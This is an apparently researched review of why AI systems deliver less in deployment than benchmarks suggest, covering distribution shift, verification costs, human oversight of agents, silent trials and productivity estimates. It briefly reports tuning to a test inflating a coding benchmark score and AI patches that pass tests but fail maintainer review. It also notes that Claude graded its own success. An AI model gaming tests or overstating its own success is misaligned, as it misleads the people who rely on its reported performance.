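The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so an expert can solve every problem that a less knowledgeable worker can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption by giving each problem two dimensions and requiring enough knowledge of both to solve it. For example, a barn claim might require knowledge of both policy wording and farm buildings. If the system is better at interpreting the wording and the claims handler knows more about barns, together they could settle a claim that neither could settle alone. The insurer would then gain by passing the system's partial work to the handler along with the claim.

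### Judgment fixed in advance

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) compare full automation with a person who uses an AI tool. They argue that a firm has to specify an automated system's judgment before work begins, while a person can adapt to each case. They call automation's resulting disadvantage the "flexibility gap".

In their model, work proceeds in rounds of improvement. In each round, the worker spots an opportunity with probability γ (gamma), and the work ends if they don't. An attempt to use the opportunity succeeds with probability p, and the worker knows how to turn the result into value with probability α (alpha). In simplified notation, the total value is

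V = γ / (1 − dγ) × (p × α × Δ − c),

where Δ is the gain from a successful improvement, c is the cost of each attempt and d is the weight given to the next round compared with the current one. Automation multiplies γ and α by factors of at most 1, which represent the judgment that it retains.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person with a tool has γ = 0.8, p = 0.9 and α = 0.9, that each improvement is worth $100, and that d = 0.95. An attempt costs $20 with a person and $2 with full automation.

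| Who does the work | Share of human judgment retained | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a tool | 100% | $203 |
| Automated system | 100% | $263 |
| Automated system | 95% | $205 |
| Automated system | 90% | $162 |

Automation costs a tenth as much per attempt, but it barely matches the person's value if it retains 95% of the judgment, and is clearly worth less at 90%. The effect is large because a missed opportunity ends the work, so the system also loses the later rounds. Agrawal and colleagues note that inflexibility does more harm when novel situations are more common. In this example, a shift that reduced the retained judgment from 95% to 90% would reduce the value of automation by about a fifth.

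They also argue that better AI tools can make full automation less attractive by making flexible human judgment more valuable. But their comparison improves only the person's tool and leaves the automated system unchanged. If one new model improved both, automation could gain more. They also assume the size of the flexibility gap and do not estimate it for any real task.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply that the flexibility gap is not a permanent human advantage. They expect it to shrink as firms record more of what experts know and as AI learns from simulations and from the results of its own work. Barn claims, for example, would stop being novel once the insurer had enough of them on file. The disagreement is partly about speed, since a firm in a fast-changing market may meet new kinds of cases as quickly as its systems learn the old ones.

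### Work that people can afford to check

For Catalini and colleagues, the lasting limit on AI's output is people's capacity to verify its work. In their model, a firm can use an AI agent productively on a task only if the agent is cheaper than a person and someone can afford to check the result. The *verifiable share* of tasks is

s = share of tasks with c_A < w and c_H < B.

c_A is the cost of automating a task, w is the wage of a person who could do it, c_H is the cost of verifying the result, and B is the most the firm will pay for verification. The total capacity for measurable work is human time plus s times agent labour. The remaining agent labour adds nothing to productive capacity, and may use up resources and create hidden risks.

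The cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w × t / S,

where t is how long it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge and S is the checker's experience. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds when the code fails to compile, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good choice. An experienced checker can judge sooner, but usually commands a higher wage. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring better checkers makes verification more expensive.

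A shift can lower the verifiable share even if the system and the checkers stay the same. Suppose the insurer will pay up to $3 to verify a claim, and verification costs $2 for a familiar claim and $10 for a novel one. The verifiable share would be 95% on the test mix and 75% on the mix in use. The system could process as many claims as before, but the work that counts as productive would fall by 21%.

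Automation may also raise the cost of checking later. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain experience by doing routine work or by practising, and lose it at a steady rate. If they permanently spend half as much time on each, their experience eventually halves too. At the same wage, the cost of checking a familiar claim would double to $4, which is above the insurer's limit, so the verifiable share would fall to zero.

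Output collapses this suddenly because the model strictly counts unchecked claims as worthless. In the insurance example, though, familiar claims are worth $7.60 each without any checks, and the insurer could check a random sample and accept the rest. Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate the model, so the verifiable share of real work is unknown. Their formula is more useful for identifying what limits output than for predicting its level.

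The paper warns that using AI to check AI, though it might ease the shortage of human time, can create false confidence because similar models tend to miss the same errors. Anthropic also saw this problem in its office shop. An AI checker could still help if its errors were different enough from those of the model it checks, or if the task had an objective test, as much programming does.

### Do people keep checking carefully?

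All these estimates assume that people check output and handle hard cases reliably. A common objection is that people get tired, defer to the system or stop looking closely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* restates Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, erodes the skills they need for those tasks, and gives them monitoring work that they are bad at sustaining.

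Suppose the insurer's staff review every decision, at $2 per claim, instead of taking over selected claims. Correcting an error is still worth $60.

| Share of errors caught | Value on the test mix | Value on the mix in use |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $6,520 | $2,200 |
| 50% | $6,260 | $4,100 |
| 80% | $7,304 | $6,440 |

Reviewing everything is worth more in use than the imperfect detector if reviewers catch 80% of the errors, but less than leaving every claim to staff if they catch only half. At that lower rate, reviews would lose money on the test mix but bring in almost twice their cost in use. An insurer that relied on its test results could therefore stop reviews just before they became worthwhile.

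#### Why a better tool can lead to worse work

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a model in which careless work can be a sensible response to a good but unreliable tool. A worker decides how much effort to put in before finding out whether the AI's help is any good. The effort is wasted if the AI has done the job, but if it hasn't, the job may fail without that effort.

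For example, suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the worker, who would give up 0.2 to avoid the effort of doing the whole job carefully, and the AI either does the whole job or contributes nothing. The worker should do the job if the AI fails more than 20% of the time. If the AI is 79% reliable, the worker does the job and every result is correct. Raising the AI's reliability to 85% leads the worker to rely on it, which reduces the share of correct results to 85%.

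The worker is still better off, with an average payoff of 0.85 instead of 0.80. The loss falls on an employer who pays for the errors but gains nothing from the saved effort. Employers could change the incentives, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that designers could also make AI slightly harder to use so that people stay involved.

Distribution shift makes the choice harder. If the insurer's staff faced these payoffs and knew only that the system was 87% accurate, they would rely on it for every claim, and 87% of decisions would be correct. If they could see that it was 96% accurate on familiar claims and 60% on novel ones, they would do the novel claims themselves, and 97% of all decisions would be correct. In Gans's model, users benefit similarly when they can see how reliable the system is.

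In a related result, Aouad and colleagues prove that making a tool do more of the job when it works, without making it fail less often, can reduce output if the benefit of extra work on a task falls off at an accelerating rate. If the benefit falls off more gradually, output always rises. The improvement also doesn't reduce output if people can fully adjust their effort after seeing what the AI has produced. The model is about effort on the task itself, so it applies to reviewers only if they decide how closely to look before they know whether the answer is good.

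#### What experiments have found

Experiments support parts of this objection. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem it could not solve, so even professionals may miss a tool's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which programmers learned to use a new software library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, including debugging. Programmers who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions kept more of the skill.

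They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that combining people with AI often fails to improve performance. The losses were greater when people made decisions than when they created something. Checking a claim is a decision, so this result is discouraging for the insurer. These studies don't show how reviewers' attention changes over months of checking, which may depend on how often they find an error. The 80% catch rate could therefore be optimistic, and a firm would have to measure its own, for example by inserting claims with known errors.

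### How firms limit AI agents

Many firms use these methods with AI agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers about 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the developers who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs.

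Short runs make sense if errors accumulate, as in Kremer's chain of steps. With independent errors and 87% accuracy per step, a run of five steps would be free of errors about half the time, and a run of ten about a quarter of the time. A person who corrects the work after five steps prevents the next five from building on a mistake.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that handles insurance approvals looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment. Other teams let agents read data but not change anything, or let only their own employees use the agents, since mistakes would do less harm in internal use.

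Some teams use a form of selective prediction in which a language model scores its confidence in each response and experts receive those with low scores. People also check a random sample of the rest, which can reveal concept shift and errors the model made with high confidence. The approvals team may learn of a mistake only through a later financial loss or a delay for a patient.

These limits don't necessarily remove the benefit of automation. Interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes to respond were still about ten times faster than people. But Pan and colleagues did not measure how much the limits reduced output or how many errors they prevented. Participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and AI developer events, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

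Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the step limits reflect real weaknesses in the models. They tested agents on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop, and even the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Weaker models often chose the wrong tool or search term, while stronger ones failed mostly because they did not infer what the instructions left unstated. Both sets of results are from 2025, so firms may now allow longer runs with more capable models. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could still remain a deliberate part of the design.

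### Limits on where a system works

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) need a different kind of limit because a moving car can't wait a day for a person, as an insurance claim can. The operator has to rule out some trips before they start, typically by specifying the streets, weather and other conditions in which the cars may carry passengers. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*.

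Driving in a new city can involve both main kinds of distribution shift. Unfamiliar road layouts and snow cause covariate shift, while different traffic laws can cause concept shift. For example, most US cities allow drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally prohibits it, so the correct action can differ between two identical junctions.

Limits based on place and weather don't depend on the system's confidence, which makes them easier to enforce. But they are crude, and rule out many trips in a new district or in light rain that would have gone well. The insurer could set a similar limit by sending every claim from a farm to staff. Suppose this sent staff 95% of novel claims but also 40% of familiar ones. The insurer would make about $5,930 per thousand claims, slightly more than with the imperfect detector, though staff would decide 54% of the claims.

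This works so well only because staff earn $5 on each claim they take. If nobody took over the excluded claims, the same limit would yield about $3,250 and the imperfect detector $4,430. A robotaxi operator without human drivers likewise earns nothing from a trip it refuses, so it has a stronger reason to make its limits more precise, or to extend them by testing in new conditions with safety drivers.

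## How can one tell whether a shortfall in output comes from distribution shift?

An automated task can yield less than its test score suggested for reasons other than unfamiliar cases. The test may have scored something other than what the employer values, people may use the tool badly, or the organisation may need time to adapt. In this last pattern, which economists call the *productivity J-curve*, a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms spend time on training and reorganisation, then raises it.

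The causes need different remedies. New training data will not help an insurer whose staff ignore the system's correct answers.

| Cause | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The cases differ | The system, working alone and marked in the same way, does worse on cases from use than on test cases |
| The test scored the wrong thing | Work that passes the test fails the employer's standard, even on the test's own cases |
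| People use the tool badly | On the same cases, people with the tool do worse than the tool alone |
| The organisation has not adapted | Single tasks improve but total output doesn't, and the shortfall shrinks with time although the model and cases stay the same |

Tuning to the test can look like distribution shift, and it contributed to the gap in OWE-Bench. A fresh sample drawn in the same way as the old test can distinguish the two, because only tuning would lower the score on it.

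The insurer could measure several causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose its test checked only whether the payout was right, but customers also need a clear letter explaining the decision.

| Claims | What counts as right | Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Payout | System | 94.2% |
| In use | Payout | System | 87.0% |
| In use | Payout and letter | System | 82.0% |
| In use | Payout and letter | Staff using the system | 79.0% |

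Shift accounts for 7.2 of the 15.2 points lost here, but the split can depend on the order of the steps. If all the bad letters concerned novel claims, applying the stricter standard to the test claims first would subtract only 1 point, because few of those claims are novel. Shift would then account for 11.2 points.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer on those tasks, although they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed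 it had cut it by 20%.

Such models did well on coding benchmarks, so distribution shift is a plausible cause of the shortfall. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

But the slowdown was greater on the tasks developers knew best. A tool can perform as well as it did in testing and still save no time for someone who is already fast.

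Inexperience with the tools explains less of the slowdown, because developers who had used the main AI code editor before slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is also evidence against a very short J-curve, although a whole team might take much longer to reorganise its work. Misplaced optimism fits the evidence better. The developers were free to work without AI, so a weak tool would slow them down mainly if they misjudged when to use it or accepted slower work because it was easier. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but had too little data to confirm any one of them.

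METR then compared the effects of distribution shift and the choice of standard more directly in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects, which took people 1.3 hours on average. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. On METR's benchmark, the same model succeeded on about half of the tasks that take people an hour. Changing the tasks while keeping the same kind of marking therefore made little difference to the success rate.

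Changing the standard made a large difference. METR staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged none ready to add to the project. Even the four that passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting.

The sample was only 18 tasks, 15 of them from one project. The 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 19% to 57%. The unfinished work also doesn't fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to fix an average submission, about half the time the original developers took to do the whole task. Prompting, waiting and checking probably used up the difference, or developers used AI in less productive ways than handing over the whole task.

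### Patches that pass the tests

A larger study by METR (2026) judged the same code by automated tests and by human review. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The automated tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

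The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. After this correction, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was 24 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, and about a third of that gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

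Distribution shift can't explain any of the 24 points, because the tasks and the code were identical under both standards. Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on their ability. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

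A test can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and METR's maintainers found this problem in one of those tasks. An employer relying on a test with many of these errors would expect too little output.

### Trials with missing tasks

METR's second developer trial, which began in August 2025, also had a problem with distribution shift. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

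METR believes the real savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks in the trial therefore differed from the tasks at work, and the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have kept people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure.

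A participant in the first trial described making similar choices in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back important or daunting tasks and large, open-ended ones. The first result may therefore also be too pessimistic. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts the later data for missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the adjustment raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%.

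The models got better between the two trials while developers gained experience with them, so the improvement in results doesn't show which cause of the slowdown went away. To look for a J-curve, researchers would have to keep the model fixed while people learned to use it.

Data from whole teams give a better view of organisational problems. *Vibe Coding* cites figures that the company Faros collected up to May 2026 for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. One would expect longer reviews if more code reached the same number of reviewers. More incidents per change suggest that the code had also become worse or the reviews less careful, so hiring more reviewers might solve only part of the problem.

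### Chatbots that did better alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) on ten medical scenarios, then tested people using those models on the same scenarios. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In the second test, 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves in the scenarios. Those who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly used web searches or their own knowledge.

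The researchers used the transcripts to locate the losses. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the models did not mention one, and at least 34 more because users left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

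The second loss is clearly a failure of use, but the first is harder to classify. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information, so the model received a partial description of the same patient instead of a full one. For the model, this is a shift in inputs, much like the shortened coding requests that Kim and colleagues tested, but a hospital might call it bad use. Either way, a chatbot that asked for the missing symptoms could recover some of the loss.

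The study also tested decisions about what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The models alone got this right only 56.3% of the time, and people using them at most 44.2%. On this question, a test of the models alone would have revealed most of the errors.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real users. A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real users. Newer models may ask better questions, but a firm would have to test them with people to find out.

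### Expected and realised gains

Some disappointing results come from unrealistic expectations. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials in software and medicine. The forecast by developers in the METR trial was wrong by 43 percentage points, the largest reversal in the review. That figure is the difference between a forecast and a result, not between two measurements of performance, so it is not a deployment gap.

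An advertised saving can differ from a measured one because the two cover different work, as the review's evidence on AI scribes shows. These tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per consultation. In two studies of scribes, doctors initially spent just over five minutes on the notes, and scribes saved them less than a minute. A scribe could hardly save five minutes on notes alone, so Microsoft's figure probably included time saved on other work.

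Low use can also make a tool look less effective than it is. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors, the AI scribe Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while another, DAX, had no clear effect. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, and those were otherwise similar, it cut note time by close to 30% in the visits where doctors used it. A firm can check for this by comparing the gain on tasks where the tool was used with the gain across all tasks.

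Distribution shift is more plausible for Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. IBM reported that the system agreed with a panel of doctors in up to 96% of lung cancer cases. A Korean study of colon cancer found 49% agreement. Counting treatments that Watson had marked "for consideration" raised this to 66%, so the definition of agreement explains 17 points of the gap. The remaining 30 points reflect differences in cancer type, patients, treatment guidelines and insurance rules. Differences in guidelines and insurance rules can change the right recommendation for the same patient, which is concept shift.

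Lobentanzer attributes the gaps mainly to poor fit with existing work, the time people spend checking, and mismatched measures. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reach a similar conclusion from 28 cases. They list nine examples in which a benchmark measured the wrong thing. In six others, the category closest to distribution shift, a good average hid failures for particular groups or places. In another six, a short test missed later effects such as the loss of skills. Both papers use cases selected to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how common each cause is.

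### When use goes better than the test

Performance in use can also exceed a test score. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied a million chat conversations with Claude and a million requests that companies' software sent to it through its API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed for it.

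The success rate was 67% in chat and 49% through the API. It fell as tasks got longer. For API requests, it reached 50% at tasks that would take a human 3.5 hours. In chat, it fell so slowly that the fitted line reaches 50% only when extended to about 19 hours. On METR's software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% at 2 hours.

Conversation probably explains part of the difference, since people can divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes. But users also choose which tasks to bring. Suppose half of all four-hour tasks are well defined, and a model succeeds on 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would succeed on 50% of tasks chosen at random. If nine out of ten tasks that users brought were well defined, it would succeed on 74%, even if conversation didn't help.

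If users become more selective as tasks get longer, the success rate will hardly fall with length. The 19-hour figure could then reflect users' choices more than the model's ability, and a firm shouldn't expect success on half of all 19-hour tasks. The firm still gets the 74% success rate on the tasks its staff choose. But that rate can mislead if the firm extends the tool to tasks its staff had been avoiding, or if a forecaster applies the rate to the whole economy.

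API customers select tasks too, choosing ones that suit automation. The API data also contain only single requests and replies, some from the middle of longer exchanges, so Claude may have marked unfinished work as failure. To isolate the benefit of conversation, researchers would have to randomly assign the same tasks to chat or to a single request.

### Designs that isolate shift

The most direct check is to have staff decide a random sample of the claims the system handles in use, without seeing its answers, and then compare their decisions with the system's. At $5 of staff time per claim, 400 claims would cost the insurer $2,000 and measure accuracy to within about 3 points, which is enough to detect the 7.2-point gap. Finding the effect of the new policy terms would require measuring accuracy on familiar claims to within one point, which would take about 2,200 familiar claims. The method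 assumes that the staff are right, or at least consistent, and METR's maintainers were not always consistent.

#### Reweighting the test

To measure how much of the gap comes from the changed mix of claims, the insurer can reweight its test results. Each novel claim in the test counts five times (25% / 5%) and each familiar one 0.79 times (75% / 95%), which gives an accuracy of 87.0%. If accuracy on the sample from use is 85.5%, something other than the new mix explains the remaining 1.5 points.

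*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops this split for the kinds of case that occur in both settings. In its example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia does worse in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model's predictions were already poor, in which case retraining on reweighted West Virginia data could help. If similar people have different job prospects in Maryland, the developer needs new data from there.

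Reweighting assumes that the right answers stay the same and that every kind of case that arises in use also appears in the test. If the test contains no barns, reweighting cannot show how well the system handles them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to address another problem, faulty data. If a new form left out the age of buildings, the claims would look different even though the customers had not changed. The insurer should then fix the form before retraining the system.

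Many firms also learn the right answer only for some cases. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for these missing outcomes and for covariate shift together. On hospital records, their error estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two. They assume that recorded features determine which outcomes become visible, so the correction could fail if, for example, loan officers relied on an impression from an interview that they never wrote down.

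#### Running the system silently

In a *silent trial*, a system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees its answers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends such trials because the data reflect the deployment distribution, including differences in equipment and working practices. A silent trial also removes the effect of users, so a fall in performance between the test and the trial suggests shift or tuning. A further fall after launch suggests that the cause is people, the organisation or the system's own influence on the cases.

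*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients.

A silent trial assumes that someone will eventually learn the right answers and that using the system won't change the cases. For instance, it would miss fraudsters who adapt to an automated claims system. It also can't measure whether patients benefit; *AI as an intervention* recommends randomised trials for that. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that methods for silent trials still vary widely and that there is no formal guidance.

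Scoring one unchanged model at several sites can show how much its performance depends on location. If no site shows the model's output to its users, differences between users can't explain the results. But the sites must define the correct answer in the same way, or differences in definition will look like distribution shift. Epic and the Michigan researchers, for example, defined sepsis differently. The comparison also fails if sites fine-tune their own versions of the model, as the hospitals did with Epic's second model.

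#### Estimating accuracy without labels

When correct answers are expensive or slow to arrive, a firm can try to estimate accuracy from the system's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a simple way to do this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The insurer's system got 5.8% of test claims wrong, so the insurer would set a confidence threshold that 5.8% of those claims fell below. If 13% of claims in use fell below that threshold, the insurer would estimate that the system was 87% accurate on claims in use. On standard image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

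This method fails if the system is overconfident on unfamiliar cases. If only 9% of the claims fell below the level, the insurer would estimate 91% and miss more than half of the gap. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to reduce this problem by correcting confidence separately for each type of answer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose model and measures how closely the first agrees with a blend of the two. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

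Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a clinic's system diagnoses influenza in every patient with a cough and in nobody else. In the test, 20% of patients had influenza. A cough was present in 90% of patients with influenza and 10% of those without it. The system was therefore right 90% of the time, and 26% of all patients had a cough.

Later, half of the patients have a cough. If other doctors have started referring more people because they cough, and a cough is as likely to mean influenza as before, this is covariate shift and accuracy falls to 83%. If there is an influenza outbreak, this is label shift and accuracy stays at 90%. The inputs and the system's answers are the same in both cases, so the clinic would have to test some patients for influenza to tell which has occurred.

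## How much does the gap change productivity estimates for a whole economy?

A firm can measure its own deployment gap on a few hundred cases. Economists estimating AI's effect on national productivity can't do that for every task, so they add up average savings on many kinds of task. Whether the total allows for errors depends on where those averages came from.

### Adding up the savings

Most of these estimates rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. By this theorem, if a task becomes cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the task's share of total costs times the percentage saving. For example, if claims handling made up 0.5% of all costs and AI made it 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.1%. Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

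The theorem can be applied without knowing how tasks depend on one another. But it is accurate only for fairly small changes, and it assumes that prices reflect the real value of what people produce. If a wrong decision harms a customer who never finds out, the calculation may omit that harm.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply the theorem to AI:

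productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per use.

In the middle scenario for 2030, labour earns 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks, and people use it 40% of the time on those tasks. Each use lowers the cost by 36%, a gain of 0.45 in natural logarithms. Multiplying these figures gives an approximate productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The model's exact solution is 2.9%, so the approximation works well for a change of this size.

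### Anthropic's adjustment for failures

In 2025 Anthropic used the theorem to turn records of chats into a growth estimate. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task with and without AI. The average saving was about 80%. The researchers weighted each task by its share of US wages and assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the data. In symbols,

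extra growth per year ≈ (1/10) × sum of [w × ln(t₀/t₁)],

where w is a task's share of wages, t₀ is the time it takes without AI and t₁ is the time with AI. The division by ten spreads the gain over a decade, by the end of which everyone is assumed to use AI. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth in labour productivity a year, about double the recent rate. It assumes that the models themselves never improve.

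This calculation treats every attempt as a success. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues repeated it with their samples of chats and API requests and got 1.8 points of extra growth from each. When they multiplied each task's logarithmic saving by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points on the chat data and 1.0 on the API data.

The chat figure matches the average success rate, since 67% of 1.8 is 1.2. The API success rate was 49%, which would give 0.9. The API figure probably differs from this because the calculation weights tasks by wages rather than by how often they occur in the data.

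The fall of 0.6 to 0.8 points reflects all failures, and the deployment gap accounts for only part of it. An economist who used a test score of 80% as the success rate would have forecast 1.4 points, which already allows for the failures seen in testing. The 13-point gap between that score and the 67% success rate in use would then account for about 0.2 points of lost growth.

### Tasks that depend on one another

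Adding up savings in this way assumes that workers can shift fairly easily towards the tasks that AI speeds up. Economists measure this ease with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper than another, people do only about 5% more of it relative to the other. Tasks that AI does not speed up then limit how much the whole job speeds up. The sums above correspond to a σ of 1.

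To allow for other values, Appel and colleagues first combine the tasks within each occupation:

S = (sum of [v × Sᵢ^ρ])^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Sᵢ is how many times faster each task becomes, v is that task's share of working time, and S is the speed-up for the whole occupation. They then add up the occupations as before.

Suppose a claims handler spends half the day deciding claims and half talking to customers. AI makes the decisions five times as fast and does nothing for the conversations. With σ at 1, the logarithmic gain is 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.80, which is 8.0 points a year over a decade. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

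S = 1 / (0.5/5 + 0.5/1) = 1.67.

That is a logarithmic gain of 0.51, or 5.1 points a year. Even if the decisions took no time, the handler's output could at most double.

If the AI succeeds 67% of the time, multiplying the logarithmic saving by 0.67 reduces the speed-up on decisions from 5 to 2.9. The table compares this example with Appel and colleagues' estimates for the US economy.

| Extra growth, points per year | Claims handler | US, chat data | US, API data |
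|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, every attempt succeeds | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, adjusted for success | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5, every attempt succeeds | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, adjusted for success | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When tasks substitute poorly, the adjustment for success lowers US growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. The slow tasks already limit output, so it matters less if AI is somewhat worse at the fast ones. Cutting the estimate by a third for failures and then by half for slow tasks therefore gives a figure that is too low. On the chat data it gives 0.6 points, while the full calculation gives 0.8.

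The right value of σ is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. When σ is 1.5, workers can specialise in whatever AI does best, so Appel and colleagues get 2.2 to 2.6 points before adjusting for success.

### What happens after a failure

Multiplying the logarithmic saving by the success rate is a generous way to treat failures. Appel and colleagues justify it by assuming that a task has many parts and that people use AI only on the parts where it works. Such people would be like the informed users in Gans's model. But the success rates come from conversations in which people had already tried the AI, so those people had presumably spent some time on the failures.

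The next table shows how much this matters for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 20 minutes with AI, when the AI succeeds 67% of the time. The last column shows what would happen to the 1.8 points if every task were like this one and σ were 1.

| What the worker does about failures | Average time | US growth, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 20 minutes | 1.8 |
| Adjustment by Appel and colleagues | 34 minutes | 1.2 |
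| Foresees them and does those cases by hand | 46 minutes | 0.9 |
| Tries AI first, then redoes them by hand | 53 minutes | 0.7 |
| Does the same, and spends 10 minutes checking every result | 63 minutes | 0.5 |

The reassuring result for poor substitutes also depends on this choice. If the claims handler foresees the failures and does those cases by hand, the gain with σ at 0.5 falls from 5.1 points to 3.1, rather than to 4.0, because the cases done by hand become one of the slow tasks that limit the job's output.

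These alternatives could be too pessimistic, because a conversation that fails may still leave a useful draft. But they all assume somebody notices the failure before it causes a more expensive problem, like the insurer's $50 errors.

### Who judged the tasks, and who chose them

Claude's judgements of its own success may be wrong. Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that they point in the right direction. If the true success rate in chat were ten percentage points lower, the productivity estimate would fall from 1.2 percentage points to about 1.0.

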